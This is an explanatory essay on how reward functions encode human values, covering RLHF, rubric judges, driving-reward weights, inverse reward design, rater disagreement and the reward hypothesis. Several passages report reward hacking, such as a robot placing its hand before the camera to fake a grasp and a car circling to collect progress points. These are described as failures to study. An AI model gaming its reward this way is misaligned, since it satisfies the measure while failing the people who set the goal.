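# How reward functions encode human values, and how far compassion and similar ideals can be specified as training signals

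## What is a reward function, and what would it mean for one to hold a value?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a learning system does or brings about. Training changes the system so that the number goes up. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error instead of copying correct examples. Engineers have used it to teach programs to play chess, robots to walk and, more recently, language models to answer questions in ways that people like. Because training favours whatever scores highly, the rule in effect defines success. Anyone who wants a system to be honest, fair or kind has to make the score reflect those qualities or instil them in some other way.

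The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* describes the technical half of getting AI systems to act on human values as formally encoding values in artificial agents so that they reliably do what they ought to do. "Encoding" can mean several things, which are hard to tell apart without knowing how the training works.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. The agent chooses according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more probable, and the cycle repeats.

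*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is the battery level, high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The robot learns when to recharge by trying different actions, and its policy shifts towards the ones that have earned the most reward.

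"The most" needs a definition, because rewards arrive at different times. The usual one is the discounted sum:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose that searching brings in two cans per step and waiting brings in one, and that a robot searching on a low battery gets two good steps before it breaks down on the third, with a penalty of 3. With γ at 0.9, searching totals 2 + 1.8 − 2.43 = 1.37 over the three steps and waiting totals 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so waiting scores higher. With γ at 0.3, searching totals 2.33 and waiting 1.39, so the robot scores higher by running its battery flat. The only difference between the two cases is γ, which a designer chose.

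For language models, the loop is usually shorter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the state as the user's prompt and the action as the entire reply, with a single, undiscounted reward once the reply is finished. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from the model they started with. Models that use tools over many steps are more like the can-collecting robot, except that the reward often comes only at the end.

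### Reward, value functions and human values

In reinforcement learning, "value" has a technical meaning distinct from the moral one. A value function gives the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect from a given state onwards if it keeps to its current policy. In chess, the natural reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. If the policy wins three out of four games from a certain position and loses the fourth, the reward in that position is 0, but its value, ignoring discounting, is 0.5. That value is a forecast of reward and doesn't measure whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

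Human values are the standards by which people judge what is worth having or doing. Lambert notes that papers on training from human feedback use "value" both in this sense and to mean expected future reward, without always distinguishing the two. This can mislead readers, since the claim that an agent "learned the value of helping" may mean only that helping tends to come before reward.

*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) argues that the mathematics of reinforcement learning involves more ethics than engineers suppose, because a reinforcement learner follows the logic of a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by how much pleasure it produces. Both take a non-moral signal from outside (pleasure in one case, reward in the other) and choose whatever they expect to produce the most of it. The structural parallel seems right, and maximizing a sum is a real commitment that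 many moral theories reject. The comparison to hedonism is weaker, because a utilitarian counts everybody's pleasure and regards it as good in itself, whereas the agent's reward is a number that a designer can attach to keeping promises as easily as to collecting drink cans. Roff herself allows that the design of the reward function decides which values the agent will realize or undermine, so those values have to come from somewhere other than the mathematics.

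### Where the number comes from

The oldest method is to write the rule by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of a rule for teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends mostly on height, with two smaller terms for the robot's movement. The researchers spent two hours on the rule, and the robot learned to flip, though not gracefully.

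Hand-written rules remain in use mainly as "verifiable rewards", where a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends them wherever the task permits. The program takes little compute and always returns the same score for the same answer, and people can work out what it trains the model to do. But the guide says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even an exact test of correctness does not determine what to reward, or by how much, since a developer may also care about style, consistency or length.

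OpenAI and DeepMind tried learning the rule from human comparisons instead. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. An algorithm searched for the reward function that best explained their choices, and the robot trained on that function. About 900 judgments, which took less than an hour of a person's time, produced a more elegant flip than the hand-written rule did. Most people can recognize a backflip or a good answer to a question without being able to write a formula for either. That is why the method spread to language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same prompt, developers train a reward model to predict the choices, and its score becomes the reward.

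The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If reply A has score r_A and reply B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a difference of 1, the formula implies that people prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the implied probabilities fit the choices people made.

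The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so 102 and 101 also give 73%, as do −5 and −6. A reward model of this type therefore has no zero point. It can rank one reply above another without showing that either is good, and Lambert observes that the preferred reply may simply be the less incorrect one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the reward model as a stand-in inferred from comparisons, not as an absolute measure. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes these comparisons as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and the influence of their culture, and warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

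In a newer method, one language model, called the judge model, scores another model's output against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each training question in medicine and science. In one version, the judge marks each item as met or unmet, and the reward is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items. An essential item weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a common pitfall 0.9.

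A rubric for replies to someone with chest pain might have one item of each type, with advice to call an ambulance as the essential item. A reply that leaves out this advice but meets every other item scores 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66. Yet Lambert reproduces a prompt for writing such rubrics that defines an essential item as one whose omission invalidates the response. The weighted sum doesn't enforce that requirement, because it lets a reply partly make up for the missing advice by meeting other items.

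Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, without fixed weights. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, this gave a relative improvement of up to 31% over a judge with no rubric. A single generic rubric for all questions did worse than rubrics specific to each question. Rubrics that a language model wrote with a reference answer in view led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics and 32.0% for model-written rubrics without a reference answer, so much of the useful judgment evidently came from the reference answers.

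A written rubric is more transparent than a learned reward model, but the reward also depends on the judge that applies the rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model under five judges and found that the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the results. Simply averaging the judges' scores did not beat the best single judge.

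Developers combine these methods. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek finished training its R1 model with verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. Developers also use language models in place of people to make comparisons. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model picks the better of two replies using a written principle. Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model.

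### Proxies and reward hacking

Whatever its source, the number is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. In OpenAI's experiments with human comparisons, researchers wanted a robot to grasp objects, and evaluators judged it from video. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want. The researchers fixed this case by adding lines to the scene that helped the evaluators judge depth.

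The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. Lambert quotes Goodhart's own formulation, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." While a robot is untrained and moves clumsily, whether a movement looks like a grasp is a fairly good guide to whether it is one. Training then searches for whatever scores highest, including positions that rarely came up before, and in those positions the robot can appear to grasp an object without grasping it. In language models, quality typically improves along with the reward for a while, then declines as the reward keeps rising.

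*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective r*, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy r̃, which training uses. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r*. The paper attributes this to compression. People want many things from a reply, but a reward is a single number, so very different replies can get the same score. Verifiable rewards have the same problem, since a checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. It is an open question how much of the reward hacking in current models this hypothesis explains, but any single score compresses what people want in this way.

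### Three senses of "encoding a value"

In the weakest sense, a reward function encodes a value when it ranks outcomes as the value would. This depends only on the reward function, so people can look for failures before training starts. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows how easily a designer can introduce one. The designer gives a robot a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and the robot shows no improvement. Escaping after ten steps earns the same total as escaping after ten thousand, so the reward doesn't favor speed, which the designer surely wanted. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze would favor faster escapes.

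In a stronger sense, a reward function holds a value if the system trained on it behaves as the value requires. A good ranking does not guarantee this, because training may fail, or may succeed only in situations like those it covered. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarizes a philosophical account that also separates intention from result. A designed value is one that designers intentionally put into a system, a realized value is one that proper use of the system tends to bring about, and a value is embedded only if it is both. Results can differ from intentions in practice. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of AI ethics research, cites work on explainable AI in which the explanations can foster an unjustified belief that a system is trustworthy, which is more or less the opposite of their purpose.

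In the strongest sense, a system holds the value itself, and the value explains what the system does. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) sets a fairly low bar for this. It treats the function of a moral value as ranking options and selecting the highest, and concludes that an agent embodies the value if its built-in model of morality leads it to choose this way reliably. That may be enough for fairness in sorting loan applications. But the standard depends heavily on reliability, which testing may not establish, since two systems can agree in every situation tested and differ in the next one.

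It also seems too low a bar for affective ideals, the values that consist partly in feeling or caring in a certain way, such as kindness, love and compassion. Compassion is concern at another's suffering together with the wish to relieve it. A man who comforts his dying neighbor in the hope of an inheritance may do everything a compassionate man would do, but he still lacks compassion. A reward for comforting words doesn't distinguish between the two men, because policies that produce the same words with the same effects earn the same reward, regardless of why they produce them.

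Motives matter even in a machine because they affect what happens when circumstances change. The man in the example will probably stop visiting if he learns that he isn't in the will. A system trained to give comfort might likewise stop acting in people's interests when doing so no longer resembles what earned the reward, which is a concern whether or not machines feel anything. Motives arguably matter less within a single conversation, if the person who needed comfort got it.

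## Which value judgments does a reward contain, and who makes them?

The designers of a reward function decide what it counts, what it leaves out, and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. They make these moral choices by listing terms and giving each a number, and they seldom describe the choices as moral.

### Terms, weights and discounts

Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums. The designer picks measurable features of an outcome, x₁ to xₙ, and gives each a weight:

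R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A feature left out of the reward effectively has a weight of zero, so training will give up any amount of it for a small gain in one that is included. For self-driving cars, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everybody outside the car. A reward that counts progress but omits the passengers' experience can teach a car to accelerate and brake violently. Double counting also causes problems. If a reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, a crash that dents the car and injures a cyclist is penalized twice for the dent and once for the injury.

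The weights work as exchange rates between outcomes. The CARLA driving simulator came out in 2017 with a reward that gives 1 point per meter of progress, and subtracts 2 points when the car moves fully onto the sidewalk and 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage. At those rates, the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimeters of progress. A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses any reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. That loss can be substantial, but it depends on how far the car still had to go, and is almost zero just short of the destination.

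Another reward, which Liang and colleagues published in 2018, subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, so hitting a pedestrian is penalized as much as hitting a car and twice as much as hitting a tree. Ten times a second, the car also earns points equal to its speed in kilometers per hour. At 60 km/h, it earns more in a fifth of a second than it loses by hitting a pedestrian. It is hard to believe that anyone involved held the views about pedestrians that this reward implies.

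The designer also has to decide whose interests the reward counts. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers, regulators and society at large, and observe that the weight each group gets will differ between vehicles and regions. They suggest, as one option, expressing everything in money and adding up the expected gains and losses of everyone affected. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used a figure of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Using money removes the need to invent weights, but it introduces another value judgment. Richer people will generally pay more for safety, so a rich pedestrian's life will count for more in the reward than a poor pedestrian's unless the designer uses the same figure for everyone.

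Even the formula for a single reward term can contain a value judgment. Suppose a reward measures progress as the share of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway then earns the same average reward as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second service, and most commuters would probably agree.

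With a discount factor of γ, an outcome k steps in the future keeps a share γᵏ of its weight. One 100 steps away keeps 37% if γ is 0.99 and about 0.003% if γ is 0.9. The length of a step determines how much real time this covers. Liang and colleagues used 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a collision two seconds ahead counted for 12% of its nominal penalty, and one ten seconds ahead for practically nothing. Huegle and colleagues (2019) used 0.99 with two-second steps, so an outcome 200 seconds ahead kept 37% of its weight. Engineers often discount because it helps the algorithm learn, and may not regard γ as a statement about the future, but it still determines how much later harm counts in the total that training tries to increase.

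### How far a car must drive to pay for a crash

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten closely, often writing to the authors for missing details. They then tested the ten reward functions without training any agents. Their main test compares three outcomes: the car stays parked, drives well but crashes halfway, or arrives. Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crash higher than staying parked.

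The undiscounted totals below are for the CARLA reward and for one that Isele and colleagues wrote in 2018 for crossing an intersection.

| Reward | Stays parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Isele and colleagues (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

The intersection reward at least ranks the outcomes in the right order. It gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second that passes. A successful crossing takes about four seconds, or 20 steps, and totals 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A car that never moves reaches the 20-second limit and totals −1. A crash halfway across totals −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.

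These totals imply a price for a collision. Let p be the share of attempted crossings that succeed. Attempting to cross scores exactly as well as staying parked when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. That is roughly five successful crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 meters long, and adding half a crossing for the drive that ends in the crash gives 5.56 × 20 meters, or about 0.11 kilometers. By this reward, a car that has a collision every 110 meters is no worse than a car that stays where it is.

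The other reward with the right order, from Cai and colleagues (2019), comes out at 1.02 kilometers per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States by multiplying the estimated rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers would count as acceptable.

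In the intersection reward, the break-even point between driving and staying parked depends on the time penalty as well as the collision penalty. The time penalty lowers the score for staying parked, which makes risky driving look better by comparison. Without it, the break-even point would be 0.21 kilometers per collision, nearly twice as far. To require even the drunk teenager's record of about 2,000 kilometers per collision, Isele and colleagues would have needed a collision penalty of around 180,000 instead of 10.

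These figures are estimates that depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, which the papers did not always report. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where crashes matter little. The rewards were also research tools, used mostly in simulators, and nobody proposed using them in cars that carry passengers. A designer could also object that a huge penalty would stop the car from learning to drive, because while it still drove badly, its best policy would be never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper level as the driving improves. That seems right to me as engineering, but the objection implies that designers set the collision penalty according to what made training work.

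Eight of the teams explained in correspondence how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained the car, watched what it did and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied, so in a sense nobody decided that a collision was worth 110 meters.

The comparison of drives and the break-even calculation are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Two others are for detecting outright faults. One is reward hacking, such as driving in circles to collect the same progress points repeatedly. The other is careless "reward shaping", which means rewarding behavior that usually leads to good results instead of the results themselves. They found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. One reward penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The remaining four checks cover warning signs: missing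 features, double counting, trial-and-error design and incomplete reporting. Only one of the ten papers they studied closely had fully reported its reward, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end a drive.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers make mistakes like these, a system might do better not to take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed an early version of this idea. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps with grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and may drive straight into it if it maximizes the reward as written.

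Their proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted, and to interpret it in light of the maps she had in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and w* the weights that would express what she wants. The model assumes that she is more likely to write w̃ if it leads to good behavior, by the standard of w*, on the training maps:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

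Here ξ is a route the robot would take on the training maps if it followed w̃, φ(ξ) lists the features of that route, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and E is the average over such routes. β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*, given the w̃ she wrote. Calculating this exactly takes too much computation, because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward she might have written. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave on the training maps under w̃, treats that behavior as β demonstrations by an expert, and infers what the expert wanted.

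The training maps had no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behavior there. The robot therefore can't learn lava's value from the written reward and should remain uncertain about it. But uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot safe. Suppose a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. The average is 0, so a robot that plans by averages will cross the lava to save a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case among the likely rewards. In this example that is −10, so the robot goes around the lava.

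In simple grid worlds this worked reliably. It also worked when the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 noisy measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as grass, dirt or target and the written reward applied to those labels, because the robot then had to reproduce behavior based on the labels using a weighted sum of the raw measurements. The main drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure. The method also assumes that some weighted sum of the available features comes close to what the designer wants.

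Inverse reward design can correct only some bad value judgments. It helps when the designer forgot something, like the lava. It helps much less when she gave a bad weight to something that was present in training, because the method assumes that behavior in the training environment was roughly what she intended. If test drives included collisions and the designer was content with the result, the method would treat the low penalty for collisions as evidence of what she wanted. The method also infers only the designer's wishes and leaves out the pedestrian's.

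### From objectives to weights

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure that people without training in machine learning could follow to get the reward right from the start. The person lists everything the task should achieve, then keeps asking why each item matters until the answers are things that matter in themselves. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, and "avoid tolls" is a way to save money. The person then chooses a measure for each of these fundamental objectives, such as the duration of the trip in seconds or its cost in dollars.

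Most of the value judgments are made in this step, and the paper's examples show how easily they go wrong. To measure how well a car minimizes collisions, Shi and Knox suggest using peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). But a car that brakes hard to avoid a child also produces a high reading. They recognize that a system can game a measure, and advise using several at once so that the only way to do well on all of them is to do roughly what the person wants. Where no measure exists, they advise breaking the objective into more concrete parts. That is easier for a car journey than for something like happiness, which they mention as an objective that people typically can't measure directly.

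The second step removes redundant measures. The designer draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it affects, and gives each variable a cost, such as the cost of measuring it. A variable is covered if it is in the reward or if all its direct causes are covered. If distance and traffic are the only causes of both trip duration and fuel use, a reward that includes distance and traffic covers all four. The designer then looks for the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything they care about. Shi and Knox prove that finding this set is equivalent to a standard network-flow problem, which computers solve quickly.

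I have some doubts about this step. It assumes that the causes on the diagram fully account for their effects, which is rarely true of outcomes like collisions. It also lets the designer replace an outcome with its causes, for example by measuring speed and following distance instead of collisions, which is close to the reward shaping that Knox and his earlier coauthors warned against.

The third step sets the weights by asking someone to choose one outcome from each of several invented pairs. Suppose a passenger values a minute saved at somewhere between $0 and $4. The designer offers a 30-minute trip for $20 or a 20-minute trip for $40. If the passenger takes the faster trip, saving ten minutes is worth more than $20 to them, so a minute is worth more than $2, which rules out half the range. Seven such questions narrow the range to about three cents. With more features, the possible weights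 form a region in several dimensions, and each answer cuts away one side of it. Shi and Knox choose each question so that the cut passes near the center of the remaining region. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of features, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the error the designer will accept.

This is a big improvement on adjusting weights until the car seems to drive well, because somebody has to decide each trade-off explicitly. But the guarantee assumes that the answers are right. Each answer permanently excludes part of the region, so one careless answer can exclude the correct weights, and later answers will never contradict it because the method doesn't revisit what it has excluded. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test how people would cope with questions like "how many minutes is a 1% higher risk of injury worth?"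 It also leaves open who should answer, and the passenger and the cyclist would presumably give different answers.

### What happens when raters disagree

Developers of language models usually train a reward model on people's comparisons of outputs instead of specifying the reward as a list of weights. This moves many of the value judgments to the raters and to whoever recruits and instructs them. The raters often disagree, and the standard method combines their choices into a single score.

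Suppose that 70% of raters prefer reply A and 30% prefer reply B. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this with a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It would fit the same difference if every rater slightly preferred A and picked it 70% of the time. The scores therefore can't show whether raters are divided or all lean slightly towards A, although this matters a great deal to the 30% who prefer B. The comparisons also don't record how strongly raters feel, so A gets the higher score even if it mildly amuses the majority and humiliates the minority.

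Training can then exaggerate the majority's lead, and it does so more when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. If β is now the strength of that penalty, training ideally makes each reply's probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). If A and B start out equally likely, a model trained with β at 1 would give A 70% of the time, matching the split among the raters. With β at 0.1, it would give A more than 99.9% of the time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used 0.02 in one experiment, which favors A even more. So the model can come to choose A almost every time when only 70% of raters preferred it, without anyone having decided that the majority should always win.

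### Values that come with the base model

Some of the values in a reward model don't come from the raters. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and training it further to produce scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines what carries over from pretraining in ten leading reward models, each built on a model from Meta's Llama family or Google's Gemma family.

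The researchers asked questions with one-word answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had the reward model score every item in its vocabulary as a reply. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that one developer's Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the same developer's Llama-based model, trained on the same comparisons, scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The new study used 54 variations of these questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The researchers sorted the answers using psychologists' word lists for "agency" (words about individual goals, such as "success") and "communion" (words about relationships, such as "friends").

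Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as one would expect if it reflects values and not just a preference for certain words. The effect was medium-sized. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words, including "Love" and "Compassion", and no agency words. Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words in the top ten, but by a smaller margin (3.67 to 2.33 on average).

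Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma models, before any reward-model training. They then trained their own reward models from both families on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, and 100,000 were not enough for a third family, Qwen. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

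How much this matters in practice is uncertain. A reward model that scores the word "compassion" highly may not do the same for a compassionate reply to a grieving user, and Christian and colleagues did not train chatbots on these reward models to see how they would behave. They point to earlier work that found similar patterns in answers a few words long, which is slight evidence that the effect extends beyond single words. Still, the experiment with identical data shows convincingly that two developers can hire the same raters, collect the same judgments and get rewards with different values because they started from different base models, which they probably did not choose for those values.

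Developers may find it hard to remove an unwanted bias from a reward without causing other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for length, since reward models often favor long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers' explanation is that the reward model favors both length and confidence, so when longer answers no longer raise the reward, training reinforces confidence more strongly.

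The usual tests would miss this because they check the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers, and the problem appears only in the answers the model gives after training. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without replacing it with another. They recommend testing the answers a model produces after optimization and measuring several other traits along with the one the developer wanted to change.

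### A reward for each person, or one for everybody

If pooling suppresses disagreement, one response is to give each person their own reward model. Blair, Larson and Law built a system for this and tested it on 30 people at the University of Waterloo (*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, 2024). *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is their shorter account.

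In the first of two studies, 21 people watched a simple computer game on a six-by-six grid. Four characters each owned an orchard and could pick apples or collect garbage. Each participant had to teach the system what respectful behavior by the main character meant to them. The system showed a few varied clips, and the participant briefly explained whether each was respectful. A language model then generated a guess about the basis for these judgments and suggested other things to consider. For example, the guess might be that staying in one's own orchard seemed to be the key, and the suggestion that stealing apples might also matter. After the participant replied, the system presented the clip whose label was most uncertain. The whole conversation then became the instructions for a language model that labeled new clips as respectful or not, and that label was the reward.

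People meant very different things by "respectful". Blair and colleagues counted 12 considerations in the conversations, including whether the character entered an orchard while its owner was away and whether it was only doing what a neighbor had done first. One participant used a single consideration and three used seven. Only one pair of participants used the same set. When everyone labeled the same 50 clips, their agreement was 0.336, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

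A small neural network trained on one person's 30 labels predicted that person's other judgments with an average accuracy of 59%, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained on all 630 labels together got 48%. The extra data didn't help, because there was no shared standard for the network to learn. The conversational system reached 68% with only four example clips per person, while a version without the reflective dialogue reached 59%.

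In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone, and they agreed more (0.460) than those in the first. This time a pooled network did about as well as individual ones when both received a list of the facts in each case (77% against 79%), and clearly better when both received pictures (77% against 67%). The conversational system scored 65%, better than the version without reflection but worse than the pooled networks. So individual rewards seem worth the effort when people differ a lot and each can supply only a few examples. The samples were small and fairly uniform, and the researchers did not train any characters or cars on the resulting rewards. The language models are also several generations old, so a current system might do better.

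The dialogue also makes it less clear whose values the system records. Many participants said that their idea of respect changed during the session, in some cases because the system had suggested something they hadn't thought of. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since people often work out their preferences only when they have to apply them. That is plausible, but the suggestions come from a language model. If pretraining gives reward models a leaning towards love or freedom, the model that makes the suggestions may well have such a leaning too. A participant's "personal" definition of respect could then come partly from the model.

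Personal fit is also the wrong goal for some decisions. It makes sense for matters that mainly affect the user, such as how blunt an assistant should be about their writing, but respect is owed to other people. If a household robot follows its owner's idea of respect when it enters a neighbor's garden, the neighbor can fairly complain. In the driving study, some participants considered the victims' gender or supposed social value. A reward could match those participants' views perfectly, but pedestrians have not agreed to be judged by it.

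When a decision affects others, people need a shared standard, and individual reward models can still help them choose one openly. Suppose three neighbors score one rule for the robot at 9, 9 and 1, and another at 6, 6 and 5. The first rule has the higher total, 19 against 17, but the second is much better for whoever fares worst. Pooled training never shows anyone this choice, whereas separate scores let the neighbors see and debate it. They would first have to agree that one person's 9 means the same as another's, which is one more exchange rate. The system in the Waterloo studies can't supply such scores yet because its final output is only a 1 or a 0, which can show that a neighbor objects but not how much.

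## Can every human value be written as a reward?

Even if the three neighbors agree exactly how the robot should behave, they may be unable to write a reward for it. Some standards of conduct can't be expressed as a single number that training adds up over time, however carefully people choose the weights.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton took the opposite view in 2004. His "reward hypothesis" holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the sum of a numerical reward, averaged over chance outcomes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which goals this is true of. They also wrote their main theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

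### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another, because neither the agent nor the world is fully predictable. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, it always leads to the better gamble. A reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

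1. Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
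5. Temporal γ-indifference: what has just happened can shrink the difference between two possible futures by a factor γ, but can't reverse which of them is better.

The theorem is about goals, and people can pursue a consistent goal badly, so inconsistent choices, though common, are no objection to it. The harder cases are those where someone violates one of its conditions after reflection and for a moral reason.

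Many of these cases involve completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better. The options aren't equally good either, because then a small bonus, such as a free plane ticket, would decide her choice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives happiness and justice as another pair that may be incomparable, and points out that anyone who writes a reward function has assumed that no such pairs exist.

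The usual way of collecting human comparisons relies on the same assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that raters must generally pick one of two replies and can't say that the two are incomparable, and concludes that current alignment methods are flawed from the start. That is too sweeping, since an assistant has to give some reply even when its users can't rank the options. But forcing a choice does lose information. If raters who can't decide choose at random, the reward model learns to score both replies equally, and a slightly neater layout can then determine which one training favors, even though the free plane ticket didn't settle the choice in the earlier example.

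Transitivity is hard for one person to reject, but groups can violate it easily. Suppose one neighbor ranks three rules for the robot A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can match all three majorities.

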